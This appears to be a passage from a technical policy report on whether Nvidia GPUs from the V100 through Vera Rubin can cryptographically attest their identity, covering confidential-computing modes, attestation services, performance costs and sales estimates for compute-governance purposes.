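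The A100 may not need such a workaround. Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* describes Ampere Protected Memory (APM), a confidential mode that Microsoft and Nvidia tried on the A100. According to Microsoft, the chip's hardware root of trust has a unique identity and a certificate created during manufacturing. It measures the firmware of the GPU and its internal microcontrollers as they start. One of these microcontrollers, SEC2, then creates a fresh attestation key, which the permanent device key endorses, and signs a report of the measurements. Nvidia's driver checks that the GPU is genuine and running approved firmware before sending it any data.

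Microsoft's Azure blog post announcing the trial also mentions a unique identity that Nvidia gives each GPU during manufacturing. Both accounts come from Microsoft, so they do not confirm each other independently, but Microsoft developed the service with Nvidia and had direct knowledge of the hardware. Nvidia's engineers built APM by writing new firmware for protections that Ampere chips already had. In this trial, then, new firmware enabled A100s to sign reports with a key from the factory.

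This seems to contradict Nvidia's product brief and Nertney's history, which presents the on-chip root of trust and the fused identity key as features of Hopper. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia's documents describe what ordinary buyers could use. Microsoft offered APM only in a private preview, on cloud machines with up to four 80-gigabyte A100s. An answer in the Nvidia developer forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* calls APM "more of a proof-of-concept" and says that in practice only Hopper supported attestation at the time. APM could keep an operator from reading data in the GPU, but it did not hide the program or prevent tampering with the computation, so it does not meet level 4. Microsoft later chose the H100, which has its own factory key, for confidential computing on GPUs.

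It is not publicly known whether every A100 has the key. The preview used 80-gigabyte chips, but Nvidia had been selling 40-gigabyte versions since 2020, and Microsoft's accounts do not cover the A800. It is also not known whether the firmware could sign reports outside the confidential mode. Level 2 requires only a certified key, so the 80-gigabyte A100 probably qualifies, and the rest of the family might too.

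| Arrangement | What can sign a report | Level |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | Nothing | 1 |
| A100 or A800 as documented for buyers, without a CEC1712 | Nothing | 1 |
| A100 with the factory key that Microsoft describes | The GPU, in APM mode | 2 |
| A100 card with a CEC1712 | The security chip on the card | Up to 3, for the card |
| Eight-GPU A100 tray with a CEC1712 | The security chip on the tray | Up to 3, for the tray |

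The claim that firmware cannot help is probably right for the V100, since nothing public suggests that the chip has a secret of its own. The claim is too strong for the A100, because an update might bring many of those chips to level 3. Only Nvidia could issue the update, since the chips reject firmware that Nvidia has not signed, and it has announced no plan to do so. Its Fleet Intelligence service accepts operating data from Ampere chips but does not offer attestation for them.

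### Other parts of the server as substitutes

If the GPU cannot sign a report, another part of the server might attest to its identity. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own keys, normally on the motherboard. Supermicro's *Security Features Descriptions* notes that management software can use a TPM to authenticate a server. The TPM also stores hashes of the software that starts the machine. NVIDIA (2025) lists measurements for one of its network switch systems that cover the BIOS (the motherboard's start-up firmware), early drivers, boot loaders and secure-boot settings, but none of these identifies an individual GPU.

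A verifier could try to use the TPM's evidence to identify the GPU. The TPM's report would show that the server had started approved software, and that software could read the GPU's serial number and pass it on. But the GPU has no key, so it sends the number unsigned, and even approved software cannot distinguish the original A100 from another device programmed to send the same number.

Suppose an inspector registers a server with eight A100s. The owner later ships the GPUs abroad and installs eight others altered to return the old serial numbers. The TPM is still on the motherboard and the approved software still runs, so the server's reports remain valid. Removing a card can change a TPM measurement if the card supplies code during start-up, but another card with the same code would produce the same measurement.

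Network cards have the same limitation. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers ConnectX-7 and later network cards and the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. These can sign reports about their own hardware and firmware. NVIDIA writes, in describing a newer switch system, that each private key is held only by the part that attests with it, so a signature is poor evidence about neighboring parts. A network card could show that it was still in use, and might record how much data passed through it, but it could not prove which GPU had produced the data. An older network card in an A100 server may not be able to sign reports at all.

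The host processor comes closer, because it can run the GPU's driver in a protected environment where the operator cannot alter it. Microsoft's researchers concluded that this arrangement also needed a root of trust in the GPU that could sign reports. Otherwise, the operator could assign the protected program a GPU with old or malicious firmware, or one without the necessary protections.

These substitutes work better when something physical ties the GPU to the server. An inspector could record the GPUs, seal the server's case and use the TPM to check remotely that the server was still running. The seal would be the evidence that nobody had replaced the GPUs, and somebody would have to go back to examine the seal.

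### How many A100s Nvidia sold

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 896,000 A100s and 121,000 A800s from February 2022 to the end of 2023. Nvidia sold more than three-quarters of those A100s in 2022, before the H100 took over, and began selling the A800 in the last quarter of that year. The combined total could be anywhere between 0.78 million and 1.32 million if the errors in all quarters ran in the same direction. Independent errors would partly cancel out, so the range is probably narrower.

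The table leaves out everything before February 2022. An older estimate by Epoch AI goes back further. It divides Nvidia's data-center revenue among chip models according to their shares in known clusters, and then subtracts chips that have probably failed. By the end of 2021, it puts Ampere chips at 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, using 16-bit numbers. An A100 can perform 312 trillion of these operations per second, so the number of chips is:

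2.2 × 10²⁰ / 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 705,000

This estimate is probably too high. For 2022 and 2023, the same method gives an increase of 6.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to about 2.1 million A100s, twice the number in the newer table. The newer table uses more detailed information about Nvidia's sales, while the older method estimates the makeup of about 80% of the market from the other 20%. Halving the original estimate to correct for this gives about 350,000 chips.

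The older method also assumes that chips go into use three months after Nvidia sells them, so some chips sold in late 2021 appear only in the next quarter's total. Halving that total, 3.1 × 10²⁰, in the same way gives about 500,000 chips. A reasonable estimate for 2020 and 2021 is 350,000 to 500,000 chips, well below the upper limit of 1.4 million calculated earlier from peak sales. January 2022 would add about 74,000 chips at the average monthly pace of February and March.

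| Period | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 (rough estimate) | 350,000 to 500,000 | None |
| January 2022 (rough estimate) | 74,000 | None |
| February to December 2022 | 702,000 | 28,000 |
| 2023 | 193,000 | 93,000 |

Together, these come to roughly 1.5 million chips, or 0.47 million H100-equivalents. That is about 2.3% of the computing power sold by all makers by the end of 2025, and about 1% of the estimated total for September 2026. Even if every A100 turned out to have a usable key, the share of the world's AI computing power that can prove its identity in hardware would rise by no more than that.

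The V100 accounts for an even smaller share. Using its older method, Epoch AI estimated that the whole Volta generation, which includes the V100, provided 8.1 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at the end of 2024, after subtracting likely failures. This equals about 81,000 H100s on the same 16-bit measure, or 0.4% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. If the method overstates Volta as it does Ampere, the true figure is lower.

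### How many remain in use

Nvidia still maintains the A100. Its DGX A100 firmware package, built in January 2026, fixes 17 listed vulnerabilities in the server's management controller and BIOS but does not change the GPU firmware. Lenovo no longer sells A100s, but its compatibility tables still list the cards as compatible with recent operating systems such as Windows Server 2025 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1.

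NVIDIA's *Version 580.105.08(Linux)/581.80(Windows)* lists the A100, A800 and V100 among the GPUs that virtual machines can use directly. The documentation for a newer driver lists support for Ampere, the A100's generation, and for the older Turing generation, but no longer for Volta, the V100's generation. V100 owners can stay on the older driver, so their chips may still be running.

Continued maintenance suggests that enough customers still run A100s to justify the work, but it does not show how many do. The roughly 44,000 A100s in State of AI Report's named clusters are too small a sample to answer that.

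Epoch AI's older model assumes that a GPU lasts five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Applying this to the sales above gives a rough estimate of 0.9 million A100s and A800s still working in December 2026, or 60% of those sold. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed lifespan. Epoch AI also tested averages of three and nine years, which would leave about 0.3 million chips and nearly all 1.5 million, respectively.

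These lifespans come from studies of hardware faults. One followed 18,688 Nvidia GPUs in a supercomputer for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures. The other counted 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days among the 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train a language model, a rate of about one failure per GPU every nine years. Many of these faults were probably repairable, so the chips may last longer. But owners sometimes remove working A100s to free up space and electricity for newer chips. Some of those go to second-hand buyers, and an A100 without a usable key is then hard to trace.

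## Nvidia's Hopper chips

Hopper is the generation after Ampere. Its main chip, the H100, reached the market in late 2022. The family also includes the H200, which has more memory, and the China-specific H800 and H20. Every H100 has a certified identity key, so the uncertainty about the A100's key does not apply here. However, Nvidia documents signed reports from Hopper chips only in a confidential mode, which is normally off.

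### How an H100 produces a signed report

The key in an H100's fuses is the private half of a 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair. Nvidia keeps the public half and issues a certificate for it. According to Nertney, a verifier can get the certificate from the chip or from an Nvidia online service, which looks it up by an identifier embedded in the chip.

Like the A100, the H100 starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, but it also measures that firmware. Hardware then prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset, so unless someone finds a flaw in it, the measurements can still describe what the chip is running months later.

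The next step involves the driver, the program through which a computer controls its GPU. In confidential mode, the driver runs inside a protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the server's operator cannot read. As the driver loads, it opens a session with the GPU using SPDM, the industry format for attestation messages. The two sides first agree on a secret key by a method called Diffie-Hellman. In its simplest version, both start from a public number *g* and do all arithmetic modulo a large prime. The GPU picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*ᵃ, while the driver picks *b* and sends *g*ᵇ. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

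(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ

Both sides now have the same key, but someone who recorded the messages cannot feasibly calculate it. The driver also retrieves the chip's certificate and signed report, because sharing a key does not prove that the other party is a genuine GPU.

### Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service

A customer can send the report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which checks the nonce, certificates and signature. It then looks up the reference values, which Nvidia publishes in signed files for each GPU model and driver version. Before comparing hashes, NRAS checks that Nvidia signed the file and has not revoked it, so a forged or withdrawn file cannot make altered firmware pass.

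NRAS returns the results in a signed token. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the token's entries, most of which are true or false, such as whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report. Another entry carries a warning if Nvidia has put the certificate on hold, a provisional form of revocation. One entry confirms that the GPU's architecture is "either AMPERE or HOPPER". The mention of Ampere fits Microsoft's account of A100s signing reports, although the entry may be left over from the A100 trial.

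A verifier who accepts the token trusts Nvidia to have run the checks correctly. Nvidia also offers software for checking reports locally. This suits sites without an internet connection, but the local copy of the revocation data can go out of date. In either case, verifiers should compare the nonce themselves. NRAS rejects a repeated nonce only if the second request reaches the same server instance as the first.

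As a further safeguard, the driver in full confidential mode accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready, which is supposed to happen after a successful attestation. But users can set the mark by hand, according to NVIDIA's release notes (NVIDIA, 2025). *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment*, a customer guide from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba Cloud, includes instructions for installing a script that sets the mark automatically at start-up, before the customer attests the GPU. A GPU can therefore accept work without having passed attestation, and only the signed report can show that it has passed.

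### Support that arrived after the chips

The first buyers of the H100 could not use these features. Nvidia added software support only in July 2023, more than half a year after the chip reached the market, according to *Nvidia Hopper H100* by Edgeless Systems, a confidential computing company. The support came in an update to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for GPUs, and was at first an early-access version that Nvidia recommended only for test data.

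Nvidia then extended the feature in stages. CUDA 12.4 made it generally available for virtual machines with a single GPU, and Nvidia published the general-release deployment guide on the same schedule, in February 2024. CUDA 12.8 added support for servers with eight GPUs. The August 2025 release let one server host several protected virtual machines, each with its own GPU.

These updates could work on chips Nvidia had already sold because the silicon had included the fused key, the measured boot process and the encryption engines from the start. Nvidia still had to write new firmware, extend the driver and build the verification procedures.

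An update helps only if the owner installs it. For the H100 and H200, the August 2025 release requires version 1.8.0 or later of Nvidia's Hopper firmware. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, owners who install version 1.8.0 cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier, a restriction known as rollback protection.

### What confidential-computing mode requires

Confidential computing on an H100 can be set to off, on or developer mode. When it is off, the chip operates as standard, with none of the confidential-computing features active. Developer mode lets programmers measure performance but disables some protections, and attestation fails in it. Nertney's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (2023) states that only a privileged command from the host can change the setting, so a customer who rents a virtual machine cannot change it. In the guide's example, querying an H100 returns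 "CC mode is off".

Each change takes effect only after a reset, during which the firmware erases the GPU's memory, so an operator has to stop any work running on the GPU before turning the mode on.

NVIDIA's *Attestation* lists a protected virtual machine and a GPU that supports confidential computing as prerequisites for a GPU report. Whether an H100 could sign a report with confidential computing mode off is not publicly documented. The identity key is in the fuses regardless of the setting, so the obstacle may be only firmware and software. But Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, which attests newer chips with the mode off, does not attest Hopper chips that way. On the present evidence, Hopper meets level 2 but not level 3, which requires signed reports in ordinary operation.

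The virtual machine in turn needs a suitable host processor, and Nvidia's list of these has changed:

| Date | AMD processors | Intel processors |
|---|---|---|
| Early access, 2023 | Milan, Genoa | Sapphire Rapids, for selected customers |
| Deployment guide, February 2024 | Those with SEV-SNP | None |
| Support table, late 2026 | Milan, Genoa | Emerald Rapids, Granite Rapids |

SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines, and TDX is Intel's equivalent. The last row comes from NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers confidential computing with containers, a common way of packaging software. Such tables show which combinations Nvidia has tested, so others may also work. H100s in a server whose processor lacks these protections still have their keys, but the owner would have to move them to another server to follow Nvidia's documented procedure.

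Confidential mode also slows some work. The GPU still calculates and reads its own memory at full speed, because Nvidia treats memory inside the chip package as safe from ordinary physical attacks and leaves it unencrypted. But the CPU has to encrypt everything it sends to the GPU. In 2023, this limited transfers to about 4 gigabytes per second, so filling an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory would take about 20 seconds. The slower transfers matter little for a chatbot that loads its model once and then answers questions for days, but they matter more for programs that constantly move data in and out of the GPU.

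Large training runs face a bigger problem. They spread one model over many servers and often use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read and write GPU memory without going through the main processor. Nvidia's 2025 release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential computing. Turning on confidential computing throughout a training cluster would therefore remove the fast path between servers, which is probably one reason operators leave the mode off.

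### Eight-GPU servers and the links between chips

Most large AI jobs need more than one GPU. In a typical Hopper server, eight GPUs exchange data through four switch chips over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection. Nvidia's 2023 white paper described a design that would encrypt this traffic and route it through an unprotected area of GPU memory, slowing the transfers.

When Nvidia later released Protected PCIe, the eight-GPU version of confidential mode, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. Traffic over PCIe, which connects the main processor to the GPUs, is still encrypted. Protected PCIe assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches to a single virtual machine, so customers cannot share a server. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that it works only in air-cooled servers.

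Data on NVLink travels unencrypted, so someone who physically tapped the links could read it. An eight-GPU Hopper server therefore does not meet level 4, which covers the links between chips. A single H100 in a suitable server can meet level 4 because it has no NVLink traffic to protect.

The lack of link encryption does not weaken the proof of identity. In Protected PCIe mode, every GPU and switch provides evidence, so a verifier can check twelve chips in each server, whereas with the A100 it can check only one security chip for the whole tray.

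An audit that uses only the usual status command could miss eight-GPU servers that can attest. Alibaba Cloud warns that the command normally returns "CC status: OFF" on these machines even when Protected PCIe is working. A separate command shows the multi-GPU setting.

### The CENSUS test on Google Cloud

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) examined whether a cloud customer could verify both the processor and the GPU of a rented machine. CENSUS, a security company in Athens, used early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel Sapphire Rapids processors, TDX and H100s. Intel's service for checking both parts together did not yet work on Google Cloud, so the engineers linked two separate attestations themselves:

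1. The customer's computer sent a nonce to a program inside the protected virtual machine.
2. The program created a certificate for a secure connection. It then obtained a signed Intel report containing the nonce and a hash of that certificate.
3. The customer's computer checked Intel's signature, the nonce and the virtual machine's measurements. It also confirmed that the hash matched the certificate.
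4. It opened an encrypted connection using the same certificate, so it had to be communicating with the virtual machine it had just checked.
5. The program confirmed that the H100 was in full confidential mode, attested it through NRAS with a second nonce, and passed on the token.
6. The customer's computer checked the token and sent its work over the same connection.

The certificate links the two attestations. The customer's computer relies on the program to attest the right GPU, and on Intel's measurements to show that the program is the expected one. It does not directly test whether the GPU belongs to that virtual machine.

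The basic procedures worked. CENSUS built its own operating-system image from Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and calculated in advance some of the measurements it should produce. At least one start-up measurement matched exactly. The engineers also used Intel's public source code to rebuild the program that signs the processor's reports, and the result had the same hash as Intel's version. They found no deviations in how Intel's keys certify one another.

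A verifier could not check other parts as thoroughly. Intel provided no way to rebuild the TDX module, the software that isolates the virtual machine, so a verifier could see its hash but not confirm what code produced it. Google offered a tool for checking the virtual machine's first-stage firmware but did not provide the source code. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's side as a proprietary and highly complex system that is hard to inspect.

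The gap most specific to the GPU was that the H100's signed report does not cover its driver, which runs on the main processor. The report covers the GPU's start-up firmware, its fuse settings and the firmware that the driver loads into it. The omission is easy to overlook because Nvidia's verification software prints a message that it has verified the driver's reference values. A malicious driver could interfere with the session keys while the GPU continued to report approved firmware. CENSUS concluded that the main processor's attestation has to cover the driver, for example by measuring the virtual machine's files.

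The customer also has to trust the companies that sign the evidence. Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key, so it could in principle produce a false report with a valid signature. CENSUS considered this unlikely, but it found a bug in Intel's checking service and reported it to Intel. CENSUS recommends checking the service's answers against the original report.

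At least one of the practical problems has since eased. Intel now lists combined attestation for single-GPU and multi-GPU H100 systems, although its list does not show whether this works on Google Cloud. The feature that divides one H100 among several customers is still not supported with confidential computing, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*. CENSUS had been unable to turn it on and did not determine why.

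In the test, both the customer and the cloud provider wanted the attestation to succeed. An export inspector may face an uncooperative owner, and attackers with physical access to a server may be able to defeat attestation.

CENSUS took about 20 minutes to set up the machine, including installing software. If an eight-GPU server that normally runs with the mode off took as long, checking it monthly would take about four hours a year, or 0.05% of its time. The server would need a suitable processor, and the owner would have to interrupt jobs for each check. The check would confirm which chips were present, but its measurements would describe the firmware loaded for the check, and the owner could load a different approved version afterward.

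### Whether other Hopper models have the same features

The H200 is the clearest case because Nvidia's current table includes it beside the H100 for both single-GPU and eight-GPU use, and the 2025 release notes list the same minimum firmware for both chips.

The evidence for the H800 is weaker. The release notes give a minimum firmware version for using the single-GPU mode on it, which implies that the chip has an identity key and can sign reports. That version, 96.00.5E.00.02, is one step above the minimum Nvidia set for the H100 in 2023, so H800 support probably dates from about then. But the current table does not list the H800, and Nvidia's Protected PCIe documentation does not mention it by name.

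The H20 is also missing from that table, but the release notes list it, and Alibaba Cloud appears to use it in confidential mode. The company rents out machines in Beijing with one or eight GPUs in this mode. Its guide, updated in March 2026, shows the output of successful checks, including one on a server with eight GPUs and four switches. The guide does not name the GPU, but Alibaba Cloud's *GPU accelerated compute optimized instance families* lists it with 96 gigabytes of memory, which matches the H20. The H100 and H800 have 80 gigabytes, and the H200 has 141.

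If these are H20s, some of the chips that Nvidia sold to China can already sign reports that a verifier outside China could check. That verifier should query Nvidia's revocation service directly. In the sample output, Nvidia's software queries Alibaba's revocation service and turns off the nonce for that query, so the software could accept an outdated answer as new.

The GH200 combines a Hopper GPU with Grace, Nvidia's own Arm-based processor. Nertney's 2023 white paper named Arm processors with a particular security extension as possible hosts for confidential computing, but the 2025 edition names only Intel and AMD processors. The release notes give no minimum firmware for the GH200. Nvidia's *Support Matrix* lists it as "bare metal only", meaning that software runs directly on the machine, whereas confidential mode requires a virtual machine. The GPU may still have a fused key like the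 H100's, but Nvidia has not documented a way to use it.

### How many Hopper chips Nvidia sold

Epoch AI's January 2026 table gives these totals through late October 2025:

| Model | Chips (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Documented attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 4.3 | 4.3 | Single-GPU and eight-GPU modes |
| H800 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Single-GPU mode |
| H20 | 1.5 | 0.22 | Single-GPU mode; eight-GPU mode probably in use |
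| GH200 | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | None |

Hopper chips made up about 26% of the computing power in that table. Sales shifted to Blackwell so quickly that the share fell to about 23% by the end of 2025. It was probably close to 11% by September 2026, if Nvidia sold few Hopper chips that year. Almost all Hopper chips should have a certified key. Nobody has published how many are in servers with a suitable processor, or how many run with confidential mode on.

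The H800 and H20 together make up only 7% of Hopper's computing power, so uncertainty about their features hardly affects a worldwide total. They matter more for export enforcement. The H20 makes up a quarter of Hopper chips by number. Its score of about 0.15 H100-equivalents understates its value for running trained models, which depends heavily on memory. Alibaba Cloud recommends its 96-gigabyte GPUs for running language models with more than 70 billion parameters.

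## Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips

Blackwell is the generation after Hopper. Nvidia began selling the B200, its first main Blackwell chip, in late 2024 and the upgraded B300 in mid-2025. Rubin, the next generation, reached customers in 2026. By the end of 2025, Blackwell chips made up about 42% of the computing power that all makers had sold, and their share has grown since, so they affect the worldwide total more than any other family.

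Blackwell chips can sign reports while they do their normal work, an ability Nvidia does not document for Hopper. The processor beside them determines whether they can also run full confidential computing. Nvidia sells most Blackwells in racks with its own Grace processor, which lacks a feature that the Intel and AMD processors in other servers have.

### Signed reports in ordinary operation

Like the H100, each Blackwell chip has a private signing key that Nvidia fuses into it at the factory. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host server.

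The main change for auditing is that Blackwell and newer chips can use their keys to sign reports with confidential-computing mode off. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service collects these reports without requiring the owner to reset the chip, set up a protected virtual machine or buy a particular processor. Blackwell therefore meets level 3. If only firmware prevents Hopper chips from signing reports with the mode off, an update could bring them to level 3 as well.

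For most Blackwells, level 3 also depends on whether the service runs on Grace. NVIDIA's setup guide, *RPM Installation*, lists one version of the service for x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make, and another for 64-bit Arm processors such as Grace. Its list of chips that support attestation makes no exception for Arm. This is good evidence that Grace racks reach level 3, but it is indirect because the guide does not name them.

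### Encrypted links between chips

Nvidia sells Blackwell chips for ordinary servers on an eight-chip board called HGX. Unlike eight-GPU Hopper servers, HGX B200 and B300 servers can encrypt the NVLink traffic between their GPUs, so they can meet level 4 if they have a suitable Intel or AMD processor.

As with Hopper, software support arrived after the chips. NVIDIA's August 2025 release supported confidential computing on Blackwell only in virtual machines with a single GPU. By late 2026, NVIDIA's table of supported platforms for confidential containers listed the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use. These containers require every GPU in a server to be in confidential mode and to belong to the same virtual machine, so two customers cannot share a server.

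Blackwell can also encrypt its connection to the main processor in hardware, if that processor supports it. This is faster than Hopper's method, which passes software-encrypted data through unprotected memory. However, the August 2025 release still used Hopper's method, and Nvidia's more recent benchmark article still lists slower transfers as one of two main causes of lost performance.

### The performance cost on Blackwell

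Nvidia measured how much confidential computing slows an HGX B300 server with an Intel processor. Its engineers ran Qwen 3.5, a Chinese model with 397 billion parameters, in a virtual machine with confidential mode off and then on. They varied the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the prompts, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Each answer was 1,024 tokens long. The table shows how much less text each GPU produced per second with confidential mode on.

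| Simultaneous requests | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Performance fell by an average of 3.9% over the 14 tests, so an operator with 1,000 GPUs would lose the output of about 39 of them. That leaves about 96% of normal performance, compared with the "up to 98%" that Nvidia advertises.

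Nvidia attributes much of the loss to the extra time it takes to send each piece of work to the GPU securely. This delay matters more when the pieces are small, which may be why the loss is usually larger with short prompts. But the delay does not explain why the loss with short prompts rose from 2.0% at four simultaneous requests to 7.5% at 128, since handling more requests at once should make each piece of work larger.

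The results also depend on recent software, and an operator with older software might lose more performance. Programs that run language models often time several versions of a calculation and choose the fastest, but the usual timers were not accurate enough to compare them in confidential mode. Engineers changed one library to read a clock on the GPU instead. They also moved the copying of finished tokens off the main path, because encrypted copies could delay the next step. Finally, they grouped small tasks so that the processor could send them together.

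The test ran one trained model on one server and did not cover training. Training moves more data between servers, so confidential mode could affect its speed quite differently. The comparison also left out symmetric memory, an option that can speed up communication between GPUs. If that option helps only when confidential mode is off, the gap between the best protected setup and the best unprotected one would be wider than the table shows.

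These losses should not apply to a chip that only signs reports with confidential mode off, because it does not have to encrypt its traffic. Even with the mode on, attestation is typically a single step at start-up and adds no delay to later requests. An operator who objects to the performance losses at level 4 could therefore still accept level 3.

### Whether Grace can host a protected environment

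Nvidia's most common Blackwell product is the NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors. The GB200 version contains B200s and the GB300 version contains B300s. In both, each Grace processor controls two GPUs.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is its equivalent of AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Arm introduced CCA with the version of its instruction set that Grace's cores use, but Grace does not support it, according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?* Nvidia had fixed Grace's design before Arm finished CCA and did not want to delay the product.

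An answer in another thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, suggests the opposite. The DGX Spark, a desktop computer with a small Grace-Blackwell chip called the GB10, does not support confidential computing. A customer asked whether this was true of all Grace-Blackwell chips, including the GB200, and was told "This is specific to the GB10".

The first answer is more credible because it gives a technical reason and agrees with Nvidia's later documents. The table of supported platforms lists only AMD and Intel processors. It also fits what an Nvidia executive said in a press briefing on Vera Rubin. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server*, the executive said the new Vera processor's confidential-computing feature made possible the first protected environment to span a whole rack. Grace racks went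 on sale more than a year before Vera Rubin racks reached customers, so they presumably could not do this.

In October 2026, however, Nvidia extended a form of confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks. At the same time, it launched Confidential Bare Metal, an arrangement for AI developers who rent whole machines from cloud companies, according to Sina's Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Google Cloud will be among the first to offer confidential computing across a whole rack, on its GB300 machines, according to ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026). The AI developer Cohere plans to use Confidential Bare Metal in a service for hosting its models.

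Because the customer's software runs without a virtual machine, the processor does not need CCA to separate it from other software on the server. But this arrangement protects the work from fewer people. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the infrastructure owner is outside the trusted boundary while the work runs, but the customer's own host software and administrators are inside it.

If an AI developer rents a GB300 rack from a cloud company, the developer can check the rack's attestation before loading a secret model, and the cloud company should then be unable to read the model. But suppose a company owns a rack and runs the software on it, and a regulator wants to run a monitoring program there that the company cannot read or alter. Confidential Bare Metal would not help, because the company's administrators are inside the trusted boundary. A confidential virtual machine on an Intel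 or AMD processor is designed to keep administrators outside that boundary.

Grace racks can therefore reach level 4 in this new mode if "operator" means the cloud company that owns the rack, but they remain at level 3 if it means whoever controls the host software. The second meaning is more useful for governance, because companies and governments often run AI on machines they own. It also better fits the definition of level 4, which requires a protected environment on the main processor.

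### Vera Rubin racks

The Vera Rubin NVL72 replaces Grace with Vera, a newer Arm-compatible processor. Nvidia's specifications for Vera list confidential computing as a feature. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack as a single security domain that covers 72 GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the connections among them. A protected environment on an HGX Blackwell server covers at most eight GPUs, so the new rack could hold a much larger model without sending data outside the protected environment.

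Based on this description, Vera Rubin racks meet level 4, although the evidence comes from product pages and a press briefing. The table of supported platforms for confidential containers does not list Rubin or Vera. NVIDIA promises nearly the same performance with encryption as without it, but its B300 benchmark cannot confirm this for a Rubin rack, which has different processors and nine times as many GPUs as the system tested. Rubin chips also reach level 3, since Fleet Intelligence attests them in ordinary operation.

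Nvidia also makes an eight-GPU version, HGX Rubin NVL8, for x86 servers. Sina reports that Nvidia extended confidential computing to these servers in October 2026.

| System | Main processor | Signed reports in ordinary operation (level 3) | Full confidential computing (level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGX B200 and B300 | Intel or AMD | Yes | Yes, with a suitable processor |
| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | Grace | Very likely | No, unless the customer's own host software counts as trusted |
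| HGX Rubin NVL8 | Intel or AMD | Yes | Yes, announced October 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Vera | Yes | Yes, according to Nvidia |

### How many Blackwells are in Grace racks

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s through late October 2025. It calls the NVL72 rack the "overwhelmingly popular form factor" for Blackwell, and State of AI Report also says that most Blackwells ship in these racks. Neither gives a percentage, so the calculation below uses an assumed share of 85%, with 70% and 95% as alternatives.

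NVIDIA rates a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, at 720 petaflops (720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) for 8-bit numbers. That figure includes the gain from skipping zeros. Without that gain, the rate is half as high, or 5 petaflops per GPU. An H100 provides 1.98 petaflops on the same basis, so each GPU in the rack equals 5 / 1.98 ≈ 2.53 H100s. Epoch AI notes that GPUs in these racks are rated 10% higher than standalone ones, so a standalone B200 or B300 equals about 2.3 H100s.

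If 85% of the 2.54 million chips are in racks, the totals are:

- **Racks:** 2.16 million chips × 2.53 ≈ 5.46 million H100-equivalents
- **Standalone:** 0.38 million chips × 2.3 ≈ 0.87 million H100-equivalents

The standalone chips then provide 0.87 / (5.46 + 0.87) ≈ 14% of Blackwell's computing power. Nearly all Blackwells meet level 3, but under the stricter meaning of "operator" only this 14% can meet level 4. This share is an upper limit, because some standalone chips may be in servers whose processors Nvidia does not support for confidential computing.

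| Share of Blackwells in Grace racks | Computing power at level 3 | Computing power that can reach level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | About 100% | 28% |
| 85% | About 100% | 14% |
| 95% | About 100% | 5% |

Prices offer a rough check on these assumptions. Epoch AI priced every Blackwell as if it were in a Grace rack, so cheaper standalone chips could explain part of the gap between its estimate and Nvidia's own count of 3 million. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges, its 2.54 million chips would have brought in about $100 billion, or $39,400 each. Spreading the same revenue over 3 million chips gives about $33,400 each. If standalone chips cost $30,000, the low end of the range that Nvidia's chief executive gave for the B200, their share of sales would have to be:

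(39,400 − 33,400) / (39,400 − 30,000) ≈ 64%

That contradicts both sources on how common the racks are. Lower prices for the racks themselves probably explain much of the gap, but the calculation is a reason not to rely on the 95% figure.

### Sales and shipments in 2026

Blackwell chips totaled about 8.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or roughly 3.4 million chips. There is no public count by model for 2026. Subtracting the other chip families from the worldwide total of roughly 42 million H100-equivalents for September 2026 gives an estimate:

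| Chips | Millions of H100-equivalents, September 2026 | Basis |
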